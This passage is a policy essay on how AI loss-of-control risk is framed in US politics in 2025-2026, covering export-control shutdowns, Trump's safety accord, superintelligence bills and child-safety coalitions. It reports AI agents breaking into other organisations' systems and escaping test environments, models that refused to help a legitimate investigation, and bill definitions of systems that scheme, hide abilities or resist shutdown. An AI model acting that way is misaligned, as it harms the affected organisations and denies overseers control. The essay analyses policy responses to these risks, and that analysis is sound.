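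The government's best argument is that rivals can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

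A jailbreak report started this episode, but only the security frame explains how it led to a worldwide shutdown in a day. Export law let officials act at once, without publishing their evidence. They used it to address misuse by foreigners, not a model acting on its own. For people who fear loss of control, the shutdown is only partly encouraging, because it proved that Washington can get a leading model switched off if the model runs on its maker's computers, the company obeys and the system doesn't resist.

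Other companies took notice, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. It reportedly received approval for a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress concludes that a voluntary system backed by such a threat is effectively licensing. That seems right, although the government let all three models go ahead within a few weeks.

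### Trump's changing tone

The clearest official language on loss of control is in a non-binding accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He had called AI risk a hoax two weeks earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that verifies them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, the controls should monitor a model's alignment as well as its usefulness for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

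Events explain that last clause better than any frame does. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too. After these incidents, Trump signed a text about models doing things that nobody asked for, even though he disliked the subject. He called the accord morally binding but said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

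Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which he now prefers to call "super intelligence." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members, who include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump's stated purpose was to keep America ahead and improve Americans' lives, with no mention of loss of control or any other threat. Putting the head of national intelligence in charge looks like securitization, and the force followed the summer's incidents and the accord, but there is little sign that the security frame produced it.

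Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. By signing the accord, he in effect accepted that AI could be dangerous, but not that the law should restrain the companies building it. The accord leaves open making its measures law later, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump has pushed back on calls for AI safety rules.

### The same threat as an argument against rules

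Most people who argue that America must stay ahead of China want less regulation, and the argument did not start with safety campaigners. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the race because it can write the rules afterwards from a position of strength.

Some of Abiri's best evidence comes from the same consultation that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted a federal law that overrides state laws (preemption), and said this would keep the national framework focused on security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted agencies to be able to assess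 powerful models quickly.

Both camps fit the theory of securitization. They differ over what has to survive.

| Step | Security case for restraint | Security case for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat? | Hendrycks and colleagues; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI companies; politicians such as Vance and Senator Ted Cruz |
| What must survive? | The state, and people's control over AI | America's lead over China |
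| Who must accept it? | The president and security officials | The White House and Congress |
| What exceptional measure follows? | Chip controls, reporting duties, sabotage of dangerous projects | Setting aside rules that would normally apply, including state laws |

Securitization usually lets a government do more than the law allows, but in the right-hand column the exceptional measure is an exemption that lets companies do more. A campaigner who persuades a senator that AI is a matter of national survival therefore still has to convince the senator of the right response, because a lobbyist can use the same belief to argue for preemption.

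Abiri answers the deregulators on national-security grounds, asking whether developing AI faster without rules makes a country safer. Giving up rules for security works only if the country's lead lasts, but AI capabilities spread fast. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. It also works only if regulation slows companies down, whereas Abiri argues that clear rules often attract investment and reduce uncertainty.

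Finally, the lead has to be worth more than the safeguards given up for it. Abiri thinks that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spread the means to build biological weapons, and in the long term push countries to deploy systems they cannot control. If every country trades safeguards for a lead, all of them end up more exposed. Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement.

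The best reply to Abiri also starts from diffusion. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American rules cannot keep them from terrorists, who will use a Chinese model. Speed can still matter when the gap is narrow, because if AI begins to automate AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a lasting one, as *Superintelligence Strategy* itself acknowledges. Restrictions can also drive customers away. The five senators, who support regulation, noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. They added that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because the American ones kept refusing to help.

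This reply is strong against slow or unpredictable rules, and against any claim that domestic regulation alone can stop misuse. It is much weaker on loss of control, because that danger begins with whoever builds the most capable system. If America leads, American rules apply where they are needed. A campaigner who wants the security frame to support restraint therefore has to keep loss of control in the argument, because it is the one threat that a bigger lead does not reduce.

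### Secrecy and discretion

Security measures are often secret and often depend on one official's judgement. Both problems appeared within weeks of the June order. The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing models in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

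The word "voluntary" adds to the problem. A writer for Just Security argued that the order had to be voluntary because it cited no statute that would support compulsory permits, and courts would have quickly stopped an attempt to require them. Export controls then gave the administration much of the same power without a legislative vote or a clear way for companies to appeal. Days after the ban, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the ban might be a preview of how Trump would regulate AI.

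Critics on the left and right fear that an administration would use control over AI for its own ends. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that blocks one company to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

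The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute instead highlights a proposal for companies to share new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would avoid the choke point, but a reckless company could ignore it.

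Some secrecy is reasonable. A published description of how a model attacks a water system would help attackers, and developers could more easily train their models to pass a published test. But the government could protect those details and still publish its procedures, its legal authority and the kinds of danger it examines. The senators asked for roughly this in their letter, requesting an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and they named "misalignment in the models themselves" among the risks to address. While the framework is unpublished, nobody outside it can check whether the government tests for loss of control.

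## Presenting AI risk as a fight with Big Tech

Campaigners make the security case mainly to officials, who can act on it in secret. They take the case against Big Tech to the public and use it to tell voters whom to blame. This campaign has brought Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders onto the same stage, and loss of control now appears in several bills before Congress. But none of those bills has become law, and policies that don't make AI any easier to control could satisfy much of the anger behind the campaign.

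### A culprit, a victim and a wrong

In this frame, a few companies and the billionaires who run them are wronging ordinary people by deciding humanity's future without their consent. When Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, he said the people must determine that future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already warned of power concentrating in "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

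This framing presents loss of control over AI as one more thing that powerful people impose from above. Voters who already blame technology companies for addictive apps or lost jobs can accept this without following a technical argument about how models learn or deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Most people think it is wrong to expose others to a serious danger without asking them, even when the odds are uncertain. This is an advantage because experts disagree sharply about the odds.

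Sanders also relies on the companies' own admissions. He argued that if their leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. A listener who distrusts professors can still find this convincing, because executives seldom call their own products dangerous. Some critics answer that talk of doom is hype for the industry.

But public consent to AI doesn't ensure that people can control it. A country could vote overwhelmingly to build superintelligence and still be unable to shut it down. Breaking up every large AI company could also leave smaller ones building the same systems. Campaigns that use this frame therefore guard against catastrophe only if they ask for more than a public say in AI development.

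### What the main texts demand

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement addresses control and consent. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on control and public buy-in, so voters could refuse superintelligence even if scientists were satisfied.

The statement's demand concerns only superintelligence, although the introduction lists other harms, from economic obsolescence to the loss of civil liberties. It does not attack billionaires. In the accompanying press release, the institute accused the companies of pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". More than 71,000 people have signed, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement's brevity probably helped attract them. It doesn't specify who would judge the consensus, how to measure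 buy-in or who would enforce the ban, so people with opposite views on all three could sign it.

The March 2026 *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is much longer. The published text has 33 principles under five themes, though Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 34. The count below includes any principle about keeping control of AI or preventing catastrophic or irreversible harm.

| Theme | Principles | Concerned with control or catastrophe |
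|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | 6 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | 1 |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | 0 |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | 0 |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** | **8** |

Eight out of 33 is about a quarter, and that count is generous, because two of the eight say only that humans must stay in charge. Four of the others would bind developers directly. They repeat the prohibition on superintelligence, require an off-switch, require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people may not be able to control, and ban designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. A government that adopted only these four would have one of the world's strictest policies on loss of control.

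The other 25 principles cover issues such as monopolies, privacy, addiction and legal liability, which give people with different worries a reason to sign. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, endorsed the declaration's "spirit" and added its own statement. It affirmed the need to keep humans in charge, but the eight policies it asked for concern issues such as collective bargaining, copyright and worker training, and none mentions superintelligence or shutdown.

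The Humans First letter of May 2026 has a narrower demand. Its signatories asked Trump for an executive order requiring developers to submit potentially dangerous frontier models for testing and government approval before release, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, and compared their proposed controls to those on nuclear materials and aircraft. They also wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

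The letter warns heavily of catastrophe, but from misuse. Its opening list of risks, quoted by Gizmodo, extends to financial systems, election integrity and the military. The signatories single out AI's ability to help design bioweapons, break into infrastructure and manipulate financial markets. They also complain that some companies have discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values, a complaint closer to the security frame than to populism.

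The signatories' remedy could address more risks than the ones they cited, because an official with the power to withhold approval could also use it to block a model that resists shutdown. Trump's voluntary June order did not grant that power, so the signatories lost on their main demand, at least on paper.

These texts are less independent of one another than they appear from their signatories. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and helped coordinate the declaration, and one of its staff, Jason Van Beek, signed the letter alongside about three dozen church leaders.

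### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The institute also organised the Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other on 15 September 2026. The timing was good for them because Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just promised to slow work on the most advanced systems, citing their growing ability to improve themselves and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

In *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report that Sanders warned of a technology that "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon then praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". On that stage, at least, both men openly stated the fear of losing control and also blamed billionaires, rather than substituting a more popular grievance for that fear.

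The frame also gave Sanders and Bannon a way to handle the awkward fact that the companies they blamed had begun asking for restraint. Sanders welcomed the companies' pledges but called them only a start. Bannon accused the chief executives of exploiting a crisis and wanting to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits. This suspicion makes a movement less likely to settle for promises, but it could also lead supporters to reject a good rule because Anthropic or OpenAI endorses it.

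*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes an event whose speakers wanted stronger AI safeguards but did not agree on what those should look like.

Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon wants Trump to use executive power because legislation on such a complicated subject would take too long. Bannon is right about the delay, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections and no bill was likely to pass before the end of the year. But an executive order requires a president willing to sign it, and it lasts only until he or a successor revokes it. In September, Bannon was asking Trump for tougher rules that Trump had just rejected.

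On China, Sanders called for a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, which would get no chips and no access to American technology. He wanted this done before Washington turned to domestic regulation, so following his priorities would delay restraints on American companies. Sanders's bill also supports export controls, but to help stop superintelligence everywhere. A quarantine alone would let American companies keep building it.

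The most important difference is between Casar's legal limits and Bannon's strong president, a contrast Straight Arrow News drew, because it determines who holds power afterwards. The gap may be smaller in practice, since Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet-level agency and a president would normally choose its head. But a statute would specify what that person must prohibit, and a court could enforce it. Under Bannon's plan, a president could forbid a model one month and approve it the next, much as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June.

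### Results in Congress

Three bills show how far the coalition has got. They differ most in what happens when a test finds that a model is dangerous.

| Bill | What a company would have to do | Power over a dangerous model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Join a federal testing programme | None from the test result itself | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
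| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Stop building superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Prohibition and supervised destruction | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Admit government evaluators and meet safety standards | The commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and longtime critic of large technology companies, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the most detailed definition of loss of control. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists seven forms, including a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts oversight and shutdown mechanisms. The list is broad enough to include minor failures, because deviating from its operators' rules is enough for a system to qualify. The Act separately defines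 "scheming", which covers a system that hides its true abilities.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department run classified tests on systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those who refused could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a company that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found. The bill would therefore give Congress evidence for later rules without requiring the government approval that Humans First wants. The computing threshold is another weakness, because a powerful model trained efficiently could fall below it, and changing the definition would need a vote in Congress.

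The bill has hardly moved. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still lists the original referral as the latest action, although Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee handling the bill, joined as a cosponsor in March. Some of the bill's concerns also appear in Blackburn's own TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A supporter quoted in the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* says that act would collect data on loss-of-control scenarios. This is perhaps the clearest case of the fear of losing control of AI appearing under an America First label.

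The superintelligence ban is where populist language most closely matches the control problem. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose pausing advanced development until a new agency has working rules and review processes. The agency would then supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

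The summary of the proposed ban counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", even if it doesn't exceed people at anything. Many people would say that today's best models already meet this standard, so the ban could cover them. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Hawley and Blumenthal use a tighter definition, which also requires that a system operate autonomously for long periods and have the potential to alter itself in ways that could get around human control. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

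The SAFE AI Act has the best claim to be a bipartisan response to the risk of losing control of AI. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges it the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills and the only one with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would address dangers that arise inside the lab. The government could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

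Maloy's language is less combative than Bannon's. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she says that companies should show "they've done their homework", and she praises the bill for its clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs, a California Democrat, is closer to the Humans First letter when she says that "no industry gets to police itself". She and Don Beyer also point to recent incidents. The evidence doesn't show that hostility to Big Tech produced the bill. A milder distrust of self-regulation, along with models that had broken out of their test environments, was enough to unite the three sponsors.

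Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then be in control, which should help Sanders and Casar get a hearing. Their bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### When anger finds another outlet

Anger at AI companies doesn't have to lead to any of these bills. Sanders and Bannon also oppose new data centres. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill's findings open with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". But the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists stable electricity bills, union labour, local consent and no taxpayer subsidies among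 the conditions for resuming construction.

A company could meet all four of those conditions and then train an uncontrollable system in the building. Sanders's bill goes further, because the law that ends the moratorium would have to address AI's dangers more broadly. A town that blocks a data centre over electricity bills has no such safeguard, because the company can build in the next county, or offer to pay for the power and ask residents to vote again.

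Public ownership would most fully answer the complaint about billionaires. Hawley and Blumenthal ask the Energy Department to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A single public owner could in principle end a commercial race and halt a project without worrying about shareholders. But it would know no better than a company how to make the system obey, and a government that believes it is racing China has its own reason to hurry. Nationalisation would also give the state the concentrated power that populists object to in companies.

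Job protection is even further from the control problem. Bannon spent more than a year warning Trump's supporters about mass unemployment, and the unions want workers to help decide how employers adopt AI. A law that stopped companies from replacing clerks with software would limit how employers use a model, but not what its developer may train. Casar's proposed ban on using personal data to set individual prices has the same limitation. Both could be good laws, but neither would make a frontier model easier to shut down.

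Defenders of the broad coalition reply that anything that slows the companies is useful. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a shortage of data centres should delay a laboratory, whatever local residents' original reasons for objecting. Researchers could use the delay to improve methods of control, and governments to write rules. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, makes this case for the moratorium, citing Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, all of whom have expressed sympathy for slowing down.

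This is a good argument for limiting computing power but a weak one for limiting only prices or hiring. Even a data-centre moratorium would leave existing sites running, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Hassabis and Amodei also said that other countries would have to slow down, and an American moratorium alone does not meet that condition. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, is open to some guardrails but rejected a moratorium on AI development for that reason, saying "We will lose the race."

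Slowing AI development also helps little unless the slowdown lasts until someone has solved the control problem. A coalition formed around electricity bills has no reason to hold out that long. If the companies offer cheap power and union jobs, its members will have what they wanted and can stop campaigning.

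## Using child protection to win support for AI rules

Parents are less likely than ratepayers to settle with an AI company, because a discount can't make up for harm to a child. This makes child-safety groups valuable allies for people who fear an AI catastrophe, and in July 2025 the two camps helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws. The White House has since offered to exempt some child-protection laws while still blocking state rules on frontier models, which could split the alliance.

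### Two uses of the same worry

A campaigner can use sequencing, which here means starting with harm to children and then arguing about something worse. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf recounts the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. His father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note, and his parents are suing its maker, OpenAI. The campaigner then argues that a company that was careless with a product teenagers use will also be careless with a far more capable system, so somebody outside the company should check its work.

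The argument supports outside checks, but it is relevant to loss of control only if the chatbot encouraged suicide despite its developer's efforts to prevent this. If the developer designed it to keep users talking, the developer had control and used it badly. Stricter liability could correct a bad design, but it would not help a developer control a system that nobody knows how to control.

Child-safety groups want states to be free to regulate companion chatbots, and groups worried about catastrophe want the same for frontier models. A federal ban on state AI laws threatens both goals, so the groups can form a coalition against it without agreeing on which danger is greater.

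### How the Senate struck the ban

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The next year Representative Brett Guthrie put a ten-year version into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to qualify.

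The budget bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republican defectors were enough to remove it. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counts four Republican senators who vocally opposed the ban from the beginning. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

Opposition grew in the last week of June. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban. The AI safety group Encode AI (2025) led a similar appeal with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance on behalf of more than 140 organisations. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also lobbied senators, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

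On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed that the ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. Politico reported that Blackburn also hoped Cruz, whose committee handles technology bills, would advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the deal collapsed within a day. On Sunday night, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work, and on Monday advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership.

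The problem was that the exemptions protected a state child safety law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law restricting companion chatbots deliberately burdens them, so a company could argue in court that the exemption did not cover it. A coalition of 130 organisations made this point in a letter on Monday, and IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* concludes that the letter appears to have prompted Blackburn's reversal. Supporters of the pause read the text differently. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new wording as a clarification that generally applicable laws had been safe all along.

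Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were also pressing Blackburn's office to abandon the deal. When Cruz would not remove the condition, Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to delete the whole ban. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

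The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who said that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the party. Mowshowitz, who usually disagrees with Chilson, believed him. The vote therefore doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

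### Which arguments moved Republicans

Blackburn's deal is the best evidence of her motives because it separated child protection from the regulation of frontier models, and speakers usually argued for both together. She accepted a text that she understood to protect children and performers but to stop states from regulating frontier models for five years. She withdrew after others persuaded her that it did not protect children and performers. Transformer inferred that a ban aimed only at state laws on extreme risks would have passed. Nobody tested this, but Blackburn's conduct supports it.

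Her own explanation is consistent with that. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, listed copyright infringement, copied voices and AI-generated sexual abuse material as the harms that states were addressing, and did not mention catastrophe. She gave particular credit to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations.

States' rights mattered most to governors and state legislators, whose own laws were at risk. The laws they defended were often about children, so states' rights was hard to separate from child protection. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she first thought of a child-protection law the state had just passed, and that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

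Hostility to Big Tech was probably the main reason the populists did not compromise. Davis had called the ban an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", and an exemption for children did not address that complaint. Thierer said in AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that Republican hostility to Big Tech "was the differentiating factor".

Catastrophic risk rarely came up. Mowshowitz, who worries about it more than anything else in AI policy, wrote that hardly anyone had mentioned it aloud except the podcaster Joe Rogan. Greene came close when she said that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, but she didn't describe a particular danger.

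Groups concerned with catastrophe still helped win the vote by organising. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute signed Monday's letter, which argued mainly from harm to children, artists and consumers. The letter also raised some objections to the ban's drafting and broadband terms, but did not mention catastrophic risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the compromise would still expose many children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act.

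Mowshowitz thinks this is honest when the aim is to stop a bad bill, because an opponent can fairly point to any real defect. To pass a good bill, he argues, advocates need to give their real reasons. A reader replied that the episode seemed to show the opposite, that campaigners should build a giant coalition by adding whatever other people care about. Blackburn's later bill is closer to the reader's advice.

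### The order, the framework and Blackburn's bill

Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Under the order, a Justice Department task force would sue states over their AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws would lose some broadband funding. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. That exemption applies only to the proposed law, so the task force could in principle challenge a state's child-safety law.

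Still, the exemption gave the administration an answer to its conservative critics. When Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed an AI bill, the White House told him it was "unfixable". An official then told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). State lawmakers replied on constitutional grounds in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling respect for the states a principle "that conservatives have long defended" (*State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI*, 2026).

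Two rival proposals for a federal law followed in March 2026. On 18 March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages, which her office summarised in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She called it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, presenting it as a way to carry out the president's order. The White House published its own recommendations, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two days later.

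| Subject | December 2025 order | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' duties to children | None yet; a later law should protect children | Parental controls, age checks, features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm | A duty of care, the Kids Online Safety Act, rules for companion chatbots |
| State child-safety laws | The proposal to Congress must spare them | "Generally applicable" laws survive | Many general state laws may survive |
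| Lawsuits against developers | Not addressed | No "open-ended liability" | Attorneys general and private parties can sue over defective design |
| Examining frontier models | Not addressed | Security agencies should understand the models and plan for concerns | An Energy Department programme collects data on loss of control and weaponisation |
| State rules on building AI | Open to lawsuits and funding penalties | Not allowed | "One federal rulebook" is the aim |

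The White House framework is weaker on child protection than it first appears. The December order would have exempted state "child safety protections" of any kind, while the framework exempts "generally applicable" laws and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as its example. A law written specifically for companion chatbots might not qualify as generally applicable. A similar ambiguity ended the Blackburn-Cruz deal.

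The framework is much clearer on frontier models. It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. It also recommends that Congress create no new body to make AI rules. States therefore could not require safety tests during training, and there would be no new federal regulator to require them instead. Security agencies would consult developers, but the framework does not recommend that Congress require any developer to submit to a test.

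Blackburn's draft covers both child protection and catastrophic AI risk. Its Energy Department programme resembles the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, although collecting data on loss of control is much weaker than having the power to stop a dangerous model. According to the National Law Review, the draft would also require developers of frontier systems to write protocols for catastrophic risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

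Supporters could endorse the same bill for different reasons. In endorsements collected by the Office of Sen. Blackburn, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network wrote about superintelligence, while Maurine Molak of ParentsSOS, who lost her son to online harms, wrote about social media addiction.

Blackburn's coalition explains her move from children and musicians in 2025 to loss of control in 2026 more simply than sequencing does. Groups worried about catastrophe had worked with her in 2025, and she gave up little by adding a clause for them. Her press releases still describe the bill as protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

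The same breadth gave opponents many provisions to attack. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected to the bill's treatment of copyright and to a study of nationalising AI laboratories. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that Blackburn and the White House also differed on developers' liability and on repealing Section 230, the law that protects websites from being held liable for what users post. The bill also depended on Blackburn, who was hoping to leave the Senate. By July 2026 she was the leading Republican candidate for governor of Tennessee, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026).

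### Advertisements for Republicans

Donors concerned about AI safety also funded the child-protection argument. Public First Action, a bipartisan non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and oversight, said by the end of June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million of this. The group is tied to three political action committees, one Republican, one Democratic and one bipartisan. Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, leads the Republican one, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed.

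Public First Action's first advertisement in Tennessee, in February, praised Blackburn for the Kids Online Safety Act and her AI bill, as Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported. The group also asked candidates for their positions on protecting children, transparency and national-security risks. Voters who saw the advertisement would learn that Blackburn protects children, while candidates who filled in the questionnaire would also have to think about transparency and national-security risks.

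A later $15 million campaign supported Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* names Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody as the first four.

Election results are a poor measure of what this money achieved. Hawley was not up for re-election in 2026, and the others represent states that usually elect Republicans, so they were likely to win anyway. Ordinary political advertising also has no comparison group, unlike the climate campaign that Goldberg's team randomised by zip code. The spending may have mattered more to politicians than to voters. Technology companies and investors had pledged $200 million to two committees that would target AI sceptics, and this spending gave Republicans who supported AI rules some reason to expect help.

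### Where the two causes separate

If Congress enacted the whole White House framework, parents would get age checks and account controls, but states could no longer regulate how companies build frontier models. Most child-safety laws govern how a company offers a product to the public, while many frontier rules govern what it does before release. The framework takes advantage of this difference, and a parents' group could accept the deal while still serving its members' interests.

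A politician can support child protection laws while opposing other AI rules. Cruz led the Senate's effort to block state AI laws, yet IAPP counts the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual deepfakes, among his legislative victories. Companies can do the same, since a developer with no social media business gives up little by backing rules for social media. Anthropic has helped to fund a group that advertised the Kids Online Safety Act, although that group also wants oversight of frontier models.

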